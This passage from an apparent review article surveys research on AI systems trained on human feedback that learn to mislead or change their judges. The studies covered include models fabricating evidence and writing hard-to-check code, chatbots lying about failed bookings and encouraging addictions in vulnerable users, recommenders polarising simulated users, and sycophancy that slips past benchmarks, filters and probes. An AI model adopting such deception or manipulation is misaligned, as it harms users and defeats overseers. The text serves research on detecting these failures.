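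Both starting models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, had 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. People then judged 250 questions per task without knowing whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. For the reading task, 35 people hired through the freelance site Upwork had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. For programming, 10 computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

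| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three runs, so almost all of the extra approval came from human error. After training with the task-specific reward model, the evaluators were less accurate than chance. The error rate rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the run, so a few gullible people do not explain the result. Reduced effort does not explain it either, because evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer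 on the trained model's programs.

According to the evaluators' explanations, both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the starting model's was often irrelevant or nonsensical. One of its arguments began by defending answer A and ended by defending B, which made the mistake easy to spot. The trained model invented plausible statistics, picked out passages that seemed to support the wrong answer, and kept its argument consistent.

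The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators found this code hard to read and relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one case, evaluators caught a mistake in a clearly written program that passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, but approved a tangled one that passed only 26.8%. The trained model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Its reward was based on only two easy tests per problem, yet its faulty programs also passed tests that people wrote later.

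As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the same models with true correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, while approval rose slightly or fell, and the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved rose much less than it had with the flawed reward. This suggests that the models learned to persuade because of the flawed reward, not because of reinforcement learning alone.

The team also tried to detect the problem with a probe, a small classifier that detects patterns in a model's internal activity. An earlier probe had scored 99.3%, on a scale where guessing scores 50%, at spotting faulty code from a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write such code when a trigger appeared. A similar probe, which the team tuned to give it the best chance, did little better than guessing on the RLHF model. One possible reason is that the trigger changes a sleeper agent's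 internal activity, whereas the RLHF model's activity may contain no sign that its program is wrong. Whatever the reason, success at detecting planted deception is weak evidence that a method will detect deception that arises unintentionally from training.

The evaluators had limited time and could only report how confident they were that an output was correct. The study did not test whether experts, more time or more detailed feedback would have reduced the effect.

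### Could the policy have learned the right answers?

A later review of the code gives a stronger reason for caution. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code for the reading task cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 89% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the questions. The reward models were given none of the passage.

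When a policy usually can't work out the right answer and its reward model can't recognise it, the policy can learn little from training except how to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reproduced the training with the general reward model, their policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the policy and the reward model the full passages. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which they also asked to reason before answering. They report that its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while the original policy's had stayed at around 50%. When they kept the new model and prompts but went back to incomplete passages, accuracy stayed near chance. However, unlike in their reproduction of the original run, it did not fall as the reward model's score rose. Access to the full passages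 therefore explains most of the improvement in accuracy, but the change of model or prompts also made a difference.

In the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues replied that they had left the passage out of the reward model's input on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They added that many developers lack the computing power to train on long texts and have to shorten them. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither choice and presents the set-up as standard RLHF. In earlier experiments where judges couldn't see the passage, they had other help, such as a debate between two models or a tool that verified quotations.

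The critique makes the reading task much weaker as evidence about ordinary RLHF, since most developers would try to give a model the text it has to answer questions about. The task still shows that persuasion can transfer. The policy learned to write arguments that scored well with a reward model that had no access to the passage, and those arguments also persuaded people who had the passage in front of them. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so they don't know how convincing people would find their improved policy's wrong answers, which still make up more than a quarter of its answers.

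The programming result has held up better. Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, both of which could encourage dense, complicated code. They did not rerun this task but say they would be somewhat surprised if the limits accounted for most of the effect. The programming run also had the largest gain in approval, and its reward imitated a human rater fairly accurately. This result is the study's best evidence that a policy rewarded for passing a hurried person's checks will learn to pass them with faulty work, although it covers only one task and one small model.

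The critique accepts the general point that training for human approval gives a policy an incentive to mislead people. It says this has already happened in deployed systems that learn from their users' feedback.

### Chatbots trained on thumbs up and thumbs down

Feedback from users is free, and it also lets a policy adapt to the person judging its answers, because the policy interacts with that person directly. A policy usually has no information about a paid rater, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

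In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on user feedback in four simulated settings.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Wants to continue a harmful behaviour, such as gambling or drinking | To encourage it |
| Booking-assistance | Can't see that the booking tool has returned an error | To claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
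| Action-advice | Is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that the user goes ahead |
| Political-questions | Reveals a political opinion while asking a question | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The chatbot started as a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all of these situations. In most settings, another copy of the same model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In the action-advice setting, GPT-4o-mini played the users because the smaller model was not realistic enough.

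In each round of training, the chatbot held a batch of conversations, starting from situations that a third model had written. The top sixteenth of conversations by rating counted as a thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs down. An algorithm called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization then made the chatbot more likely to give replies like those in the first group and less likely to give replies like those in the second. The updated chatbot started the next round, and training continued until ratings stopped rising.

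Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling addiction was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to avoid getting caught. Williams and colleagues found similar changes in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

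The booking setting is a conversational version of the hidden error log. Users who heard about the error tended to give low ratings, and those who heard that the booking had succeeded gave high ones. Both groups wanted a real booking throughout, so this is a clear case of misleading the overseer.

The other settings fit the definition less well. Someone who asks for approval of a gambling habit may fully understand the chatbot's reply and only regret it later. In the action-advice setting, users who took the harmful action had a good experience in the simulation and then gave higher ratings, so the chatbot gained by changing what users did. Williams and colleagues call all these behaviours "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person's preferences or values.

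### When only a few users are susceptible

Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging an addiction, and in a further experiment only 2% of the therapy-talk users rewarded the chatbot for doing so. The chatbot's background notes implied that these users were gullible or overly dependent on it, and that the rest were independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% while still giving the others appropriate advice.

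Being rare gives these users little protection if the chatbot can tell them apart from everyone else. Suppose a harmful reply gains one point with a susceptible user and loses one point with anybody else. A chatbot that can't tell users apart gains points overall from harmful replies only if more than half of all users are susceptible, but one that can tell gains points by giving harmful replies just to susceptible users, however few there are. Rarity can still slow the learning, because the chatbot gets fewer examples.

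Williams and colleagues also tried other cues, because the notes about gullibility might have made the chatbot's task too easy. Half of the users were susceptible. When the only cue was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to target the susceptible users even faster. In another version, both groups started with identical messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart by their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with the others.

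These changes mostly did not show up on standard safety benchmarks for toxic language and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Even chatbots trained entirely on susceptible users often scored about the same as before training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ at all. A general benchmark is unlikely to contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour, and an average over many ordinary prompts would hide a problem that affects few of them.

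The team also asked a trained therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning before it replied. In this reasoning, the chatbot hardly ever reconsidered a harmful reply. It almost always argued that the reply was for the user's own good, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. Training had not rewarded written reasoning, so this habit developed as a side effect. The written reasoning may not reflect how the chatbot chose its reply, so it is weak evidence that the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone.

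### Safety training and filters

The team tried two ways to prevent the harmful behaviour. They first mixed examples from two public safety datasets into every round of training. Even when these examples made up three quarters of the data, they had little effect on what the chatbot learned. But they improved its scores on the sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the chatbot was safer than it was.

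They then used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training, and tested several versions of this filter. One simply told the judge to look for harmful behaviour, another gave it a list of principles, and a third had it rate harm on a five-point scale and removed anything rated above two. A fourth kept the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none worked best in every setting.

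In booking-assistance, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users could have discovered the lie when their booking turned out not to exist, but they would have had much more trouble noticing that the chatbot had steered them away from a trip to avoid mentioning an error.

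Williams and colleagues found two reasons for the filters' limited success. In booking-assistance and action-advice, the judge often failed to recognise subtle manipulation, so harmful conversations stayed in the training data. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge removed most clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned from the borderline ones that remained and then behaved in ways the judge would have rejected. A filter in effect adds a second overseer, whose mistakes the policy can also benefit from.

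### What simulated users cannot show

The simulated users in these experiments were themselves models of an overseer, so their high ratings could be a result of model exploitation. A language model playing a dependent patient might approve of any warm and encouraging reply, even one that could alarm a real patient. Only ratings from real people could show how much of the chatbot's success would carry over to them. The success is more likely to carry over in the booking setting, where real users couldn't see the error either and would probably be pleased to hear that their booking had gone through. It is most in doubt for therapy-talk, where the result depends on how vulnerable people would respond to dangerous advice.

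The simulations also can't show how common such users are. The experiment in which they made up 2% of users shows that a small group is enough in principle, but the researchers decided how that group would behave. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the set-up were unrealistic, since the booking tool failed every time and harmful actions reliably led to good experiences. They claim only that training on user feedback can produce these behaviours, and their results do not estimate how often this happens in deployed chatbots.

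The experiments also provide little evidence about influence over long periods. Most of the training covered only one or two replies from the chatbot. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to produce more harmful behaviour than training on short ones.

An equivalent experiment on real people would mean repeatedly deploying chatbots that were learning to exploit them, which would be expensive and, in settings like therapy, hard to justify ethically. Williams and colleagues instead cited Wen and colleagues' study as evidence that real people can be fooled when the stakes are lower. Carroll, who co-led the chatbot experiments, has since helped to show that the reading half of that study is weaker than it first appeared, so the evidence now comes mostly from the programming half.

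## Changing the person who judges

Suppose a video platform keeps showing political clips to someone who rarely watches politics. The viewer skips them at first, but after a few weeks knows the people and their disputes and watches most clips to the end. Watch time has risen because the viewer has changed. The clips are no better than before, and nobody has misled the viewer about what is in them.

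To measure such a gain, write h(y, θ) for the rating that a person in state θ gives to an output y. The state covers whatever affects the person's judgement, including beliefs, preferences, moods and habits. If contact with the policy moves someone from θ₀ to θ₁, then

gain from changing the overseer = average of h(y, θ₁) − average of h(y, θ₀)

Both averages use the same outputs, and the person has the same information about them each time. A policy that misleads people loses its advantage once they can see its work better, as the robot hand would have if people had also watched it through a second camera. A better view wouldn't help the viewer of political clips, who already sees the whole clip. People also change for other reasons over a few weeks, so a fair measurement needs a comparison group that had no contact with the policy.

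It is also less clear what the true score is when the judge changes. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant is rewarded for her future satisfaction, and has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than holding her to her diet. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content. The assistant did well by her new standards, but not by the ones she had when she asked for help. Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best by every set of standards the person could end up with.

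### From an action to a later reward

A policy can gain by changing people only if an influence path connects its actions to its reward:

action → person's state → later feedback → reward

In the opening example, the policy shows a political clip, which makes the viewer more interested in politics. The viewer then watches later clips for longer, and the policy earns more reward. The platform wants the policy to earn reward by a shorter path, in which it shows a clip that the viewer enjoys and watches. The training algorithm receives only the total reward from both paths.

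Researchers draw such paths as causal influence diagrams, in which arrows link a system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the reward. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) argues that a diagram of a recommender has to include people's hidden interests as well as their recorded clicks. It describes two students who clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appeared in the cover photos. The first student is more likely to click on an article about federal politics, even though their logs are identical, so hidden interests affect later clicks. Reading can in turn change those interests, which completes the influence path.

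Everitt, Carey and colleagues introduced the term "instrumental control incentive" for a system's incentive to influence something because this raises its reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans explain that a recommender has a reason to change its users only if it can change them and the change raises its expected reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows that if the causal diagram leaves out a real causal link, it can miss an incentive that the real system has.

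The requirement of ability corrects an older definition, which required only that a system would gain if it could set a variable however it liked. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticises that definition for including events the system can't feasibly bring about. For example, a video feed would get more watch time if all its viewers retired early, but it can't make them retire.

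### How far ahead training looks

Influencing the overseer often lowers reward at first and raises it later. Whether it is worthwhile therefore depends on the planning horizon, the number of future steps whose reward counts when training evaluates an action.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first one earns −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each later one at +100. Suppose doing nothing earns zero before Bob changes.

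| Steps that count | Total reward for always showing conspiracy theories | Total reward for never showing them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 800 | 0 |

From three steps onwards, the best policy converts Bob and keeps him converted. More generally, if changing a person costs c once and gains g at every later step, it pays over H steps when

g · (H − 1) > c

Many algorithms have no fixed horizon and instead multiply the value of reward by a factor γ for each step of delay. Over an endless interaction, the change then increases total discounted reward if the loss c is less than g · γ/(1 − γ). This limit is nine times the gain per step when γ is 0.9, and 999 times the gain when γ is 0.999.

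Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for cases where a person has two possible states and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the average long-run reward after the change can exceed the best average available without it, then every optimal policy makes the change once the horizon is long enough, because any reward lost in making the change is lost only once, while the gain keeps accumulating.

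Shortening the horizon removes only some of these incentives. Clickbait earns a click now but makes people trust later recommendations less. A policy optimized only for the next click will keep choosing clickbait, whereas a longer horizon can show that clickbait loses clicks overall. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon also allows slow kinds of influence, such as building a habit, that no policy could achieve in a single step.

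The timing of the rating also matters. If Bob rates the first conspiracy theory after it has converted him, it earns +100 instead of −100, so the influence is rewarded immediately. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to this case because raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer that wins a rater over can therefore get a higher rating straight away. The same can happen when a chatbot's user presses thumbs up at the end of a conversation.

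### Manipulation and teaching

Almost any system that people use will influence them, whether or not it has an incentive to. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper defines a system as influencing people if their states develop differently than they would under a policy that does nothing. The system's objective creates an incentive for influence only if every policy that maximises the objective influences people. A recommender might make viewers angrier as a side effect of showing popular clips, even if calm viewers would have clicked just as often. Another recommender might have an incentive to make people angry but never learn how, because it has too little data or training.

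Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, identify four criteria that definitions of manipulation draw on. One is incentive, meaning that influencing people raises the system's reward in training. Another is intent, meaning that the system reliably acts on that incentive as if it were reasoning or planning, which requires no claim about whether it has a mind. One possible test for intent is to change how the system's actions affect people. If its behaviour adapts in a way that preserves its influence, the influence is probably not accidental.

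Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. When people are aware of the influence, Carroll and colleagues call it persuasion if those people agree to it and coercion if they don't. It is harder to say exactly what people must be unaware of, since most users know that software chooses their feed but few know what it is trained to maximise. A more recent definition, in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), requires both that the AI steers the user covertly and that its objective is hidden from the user.

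Judging harm, the remaining criterion, requires estimating how the person would have developed without the system and deciding which differences are bad. Neither is easy for political opinions. Someone might have moved left or right without the feed, and people will disagree about whether that would have been an improvement.

Teaching shows that incentive and intent are not enough to make influence manipulative. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. But students can know that the program is teaching them, consent to the teaching and benefit from it. If they also come to enjoy maths and rate the program more highly, it has gained from changing its overseers, and nobody would object. So a positive gain by the formula above doesn't by itself indicate harm.

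### A recommender that polarised simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans define "user tampering" in a way that separates an incentive from a side effect. Let π be the policy that a recommender learned. Let π′ be the policy that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations could not affect users' later preferences. The recommender exploits user tampering if there is some situation s in which

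π(s) ≠ π′(s)

A recommender that changes people only by accident would make the same choices in both worlds. Under this definition, the problem also differs from tampering with a reward function, because a click is always worth one point and the recommender changes only how likely the user is to click.

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea with a simulated news feed that makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Three numbers describe a user: the probabilities of clicking on an article from each source. The "strong left" user starts at 0.4 for the left-wing source and 0.1 for each of the others. When the feed shows left-wing users a right-wing article, they become more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. Right-wing users likewise become more likely to click on right-wing articles after seeing a left-wing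 one, and centrists don't polarise. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation on social media.

The recommender's only inputs were how often it had shown each source and how many clicks each had received. It used Q-learning, an RL method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. The team chose a simple version that provably converges on the best policy, so that they would not mistake a failure to find the tampering strategy for evidence that no such strategy existed.

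With left-wing users, the trained recommender went through three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter, it mainly showed right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it showed left-wing articles to users who were by then more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrists what they already liked. The pattern also appeared with simulated users whose profiles were not used in training.

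A rough calculation shows why the middle phase increases total clicks. Suppose one right-wing article raises the strong left user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles from 0.40 to 0.44. The recommender loses 0.3 expected clicks by showing it instead of a left-wing article. With 20 recommendations left, the higher probability adds 0.8 expected clicks. With only seven left, it adds 0.28, which is less than the 0.3 lost, so the recommender gets the most clicks by polarising people early and stopping well before the end.

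Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the tampering policy with a simple baseline that recommends at random for the first ten articles and then sticks to whichever source has done best. The baseline earned similar reward without any strategy for polarising people, yet repeated training runs converged on the tampering policy. A developer might therefore be able to avoid tampering while losing little reward, but can't expect ordinary training to avoid it when tampering earns even slightly more.

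The comparison has a weakness, because random recommendations also polarise people. On average, about three of the baseline's first ten articles come from the opposing source, which increases later clicks. The similar rewards therefore don't show how well a recommender would do with users whose opinions stayed fixed. The experiments also don't show how strongly real people react, since Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarisation rule themselves. If real readers did not polarise in this way, the middle phase would only waste recommendations. The simulation does show that a standard algorithm can discover a way to influence people without being told about it, and use it differently for different people.

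### Seven weeks on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on a real feed. In the summer of 2023, when Elon Musk already owned X, the researchers recruited active users in the United States and randomly assigned them to X's algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. They paid participants to stay on the assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

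About three quarters of the participants already used the algorithmic feed, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. The team could therefore separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off. Each figure below compares people who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (percentage points) | Algorithm switched off (percentage points) |
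|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off are. The individual estimates are imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 10.2 points for the Trump investigations. But an index combining all the questions about policy and current events also moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Party allegiance and hostility towards the other party did not change.

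Sample size can't explain the asymmetry, because the comparison that showed no effect included about three times as many people. Gauthier and colleagues instead point to the accounts that people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed about 20% more conservative posts, 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer posts by news organisations. People who switched to it began to follow conservative activists. Even their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Users who turned the algorithm off kept following the accounts they had found through it, so much of its influence remained.

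Another possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users, for instance by wanting more control, and may react differently to the same posts. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits did not remove the asymmetry, but the team could not adjust for traits it had not measured. The opinion shifts also seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed.

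The asymmetry helps make sense of earlier null results. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. This changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. Switching the algorithm off had no political effect on X either. The Meta result is therefore compatible with a lasting effect from the first months or years of exposure. It isn't evidence of such an effect, because the experiment did not switch the algorithm on for people who had not been using it, and Meta's feeds may have influenced people less than X's did.

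The X experiment shows an effect on people, but it does not show that the algorithm was optimising for that effect. The released code described earlier suggests that X ranks posts by predicted reactions. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. A ranker optimising only for the next like could have favoured conservative activists because their posts got reactions, and changed opinions as a by-product. This would not be tampering by Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, since the ranker would have chosen the same posts for people whose opinions could not change.

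People who switched to the algorithm became more engaged with X, but more engaging posts could explain that without any change of opinion. To show that the algorithm had an incentive to change opinions, researchers would need evidence that the new opinions increased engagement and that X's training credited earlier recommendations for that increase. Gauthier and colleagues also note that a feed's effects depend on its owner's preferences, so a person could have decided to favour some of the content.

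A ranker that doesn't plan long-term may also have an incentive to influence people. Carroll and colleagues point out that companies repeatedly retrain and adjust their systems and keep the versions that do well. This process can favour long-term influence even when each version predicts only the next click.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Chat assistants can influence how people judge their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, across several kinds of request. The models sided with the writer in 51% of posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

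Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where the Reddit community had blamed the person they were playing, and read a reply that either supported or criticised that person. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. According to an earlier preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), both versions of this chatbot were GPT-4o, one instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

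Participants gave their answers on seven-point scales. The table shows how far those who received support differed from those who received criticism.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with varied tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with varied stated source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
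| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repairing the relationship meant, for example, apologising or changing one's own behaviour. In an additional analysis of messages that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. Neither a warmer tone nor being told that the reply came from an AI made a difference to these judgements, although participants trusted the same reply less when they were told it came from an AI rather than a human.

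People nevertheless rated the supportive answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source of those answers more and were more willing to return to it. A developer who trained on such ratings would reward answers that made people surer of themselves and less willing to apologise.

Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral replies as support. The differences in the table therefore combine the effect of support with the effect of criticism, and some participants may have moved mainly because a chatbot told them they were wrong. The live chats also had no independent verdict on who was to blame, so the imagined disputes are better evidence that support moved people away from what outsiders would conclude.

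The experiments also do not show whether the change in judgement caused the higher ratings. People may have become convinced that they were right and then rated the reply highly because it seemed sensible, which would be a complete influence path. Or they may simply have enjoyed the support, and would have given the same rating even if their opinion of the dispute had not changed. Training on the ratings would encourage supportive answers either way, but it would give a policy an incentive to change people's beliefs only if the first explanation is correct.

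### Approval and regret in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for similar patterns among users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for signs that a conversation could distort someone's view of reality, or lead them to hand over a moral judgement or a decision that depends on their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely reveals a person's values or what they did next.

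Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), which would be 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. It was also more common among users who seemed vulnerable, the kind of people Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbots learned to single out.

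Usually the user proposed the distorted belief, such as being the target of a conspiracy, and Claude confirmed it. The user then built on the confirmation and sought more. This makes it hard to tell from a transcript how much Claude changed a belief and how much it went along with one that was already growing.

The team then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds. When the transcript contained signs that the harm had happened, approval was still above average if users had adopted a false belief, but well below average if they had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then feeling it wasn't really them.

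We would expect this difference if users give bad feedback only for harm they notice. Most users who had adopted a false belief still held it, and rated the conversation accordingly. But part of the difference comes from the method. The classifier often identified harmful actions from users' expressions of regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to press thumbs up. Someone who sent a bad message and never mentioned it again would not appear in the figures.

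The ratings also don't establish that users approved because of the distortion. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more challenging reply. The classifier is imprecise too. Its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

Sharma and colleagues tested what a learned model would reward by writing 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers and having Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used a reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to score and select the answers. Selecting more strongly for high scores did not change the share of disempowering answers much. The scores did not show the preference for such answers that appeared in users' raw ratings, but training a policy on the reward model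 would have done little to discourage them.

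## Cases that are hard to classify

Two questions help to tell these failures apart for any output that training has made more common. The fresh-look question is whether the person, shown the output afresh, would give it the same score as the learned model did. If not, the policy has exploited the model. The full-information question is whether the same person, fully informed and not yet influenced, would agree with that fresh rating. If not, the policy has misled or changed the person.

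The robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object passes the fresh look but fails on full information, and the chatbot that kept apologising fails the fresh look. Other cases are harder to classify because a rating can depend on what the person was asked and which options they had, and sometimes no person gave a rating.

### A flaw copied from the raters

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined the datasets behind an open reward model and found that annotators chose hedged answers, with phrases such as "I think it's", 9% less often than plain ones. They also chose plain answers slightly more often than emphatic ones ("I'm sure it's"). The reward model learned the same order. On questions about capital cities, its average score was 4.03 for plain wording, 0.82 for emphatic wording and −1.86 for hedged wording.

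Such scores train a policy to leave out its doubts. In a separate experiment, participants relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, so leaving out a hedge leads people to trust an answer even when it is wrong. An annotator who doesn't know that a plain answer is wrong will again prefer it to a hedged one, so it passes the fresh look, but an annotator who knew would reject it. By these tests the policy has misled its overseer, even though the reward model predicted the raters' preferences accurately and the raters disliked hedging before training began.

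However, the reward model may have exaggerated the annotators' bias toward plain wording over hedged wording. If its scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.9-point gap between the two means that plain wording should win more than 99% of comparisons. The annotators' preference was far weaker, though this comparison is rough because their pairs differed in much besides hedging. If the reward model did exaggerate the bias, part of the gain from dropping hedges would be model exploitation.

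Optimising against a reward model can make a policy almost always do what raters only slightly prefer, even when the reward model matches those raters perfectly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses such a reward model, trained on unlimited data. If raters lean towards answers that agree with a user's false belief, some further optimisation makes the policy agree more often. Suppose raters prefer agreement to correction 60% of the time, and the starting model agrees half the time. Under the exact solution to the training objective, the policy agrees 60% of the time when β, the penalty for departing from the starting model, is 1. It agrees 69% of the time when β is 0.5, and 98% when β is 0.1. Raters who prefer agreement 60% of the time have not asked for a policy that agrees 98% of the time, but asking about one answer at a time doesn't reveal the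 difference.

Testing only a reward model can't show whether people share its bias. Shapira and colleagues found that, for roughly 30–40% of prompts containing a user's mistake, public reward models on average scored responses that agreed with the user above responses that corrected them. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical answers, and reward models consistently favoured the version with the higher score, whether or not annotators had chosen that answer. Both results could come from human error that the models copied, from the models' own error, or from a mixture.

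In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' preferences with fresh human judgments. They made 100 pairs of answers for each of five features, using a language model to add the feature while keeping the rest of the answer much the same. Three people then judged each pair. Overall, the preferences of four reward models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The rate was about 15% for list formatting but above 50% for jargon and for vagueness. In the reward models' training data, when only one answer had jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Here too, a slight preference in the data seems to have become a strong one in the model.

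How to classify flattery depends on whether the reward models are compared with people on average or pair by pair. The reward models favored flattering answers about as often as people did, but they often ranked particular pairs differently, and a comparison of averages would miss those errors.

The learned model's preference for lists closely matched the overseer's, and it is unclear whether that preference is a flaw. Full information can correct a factual mistake, such as one about a capital city, but it can't show that a taste is wrong. Someone who finds lists easier to read would still like them after learning everything about the answer, while someone who mistook a thin answer for a thorough one because of its numbered points might not.

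### Meta's trial of Love reactions

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can react to a message with a heart, called a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a team at Meta used these reactions to train a policy, then tested it on the public.

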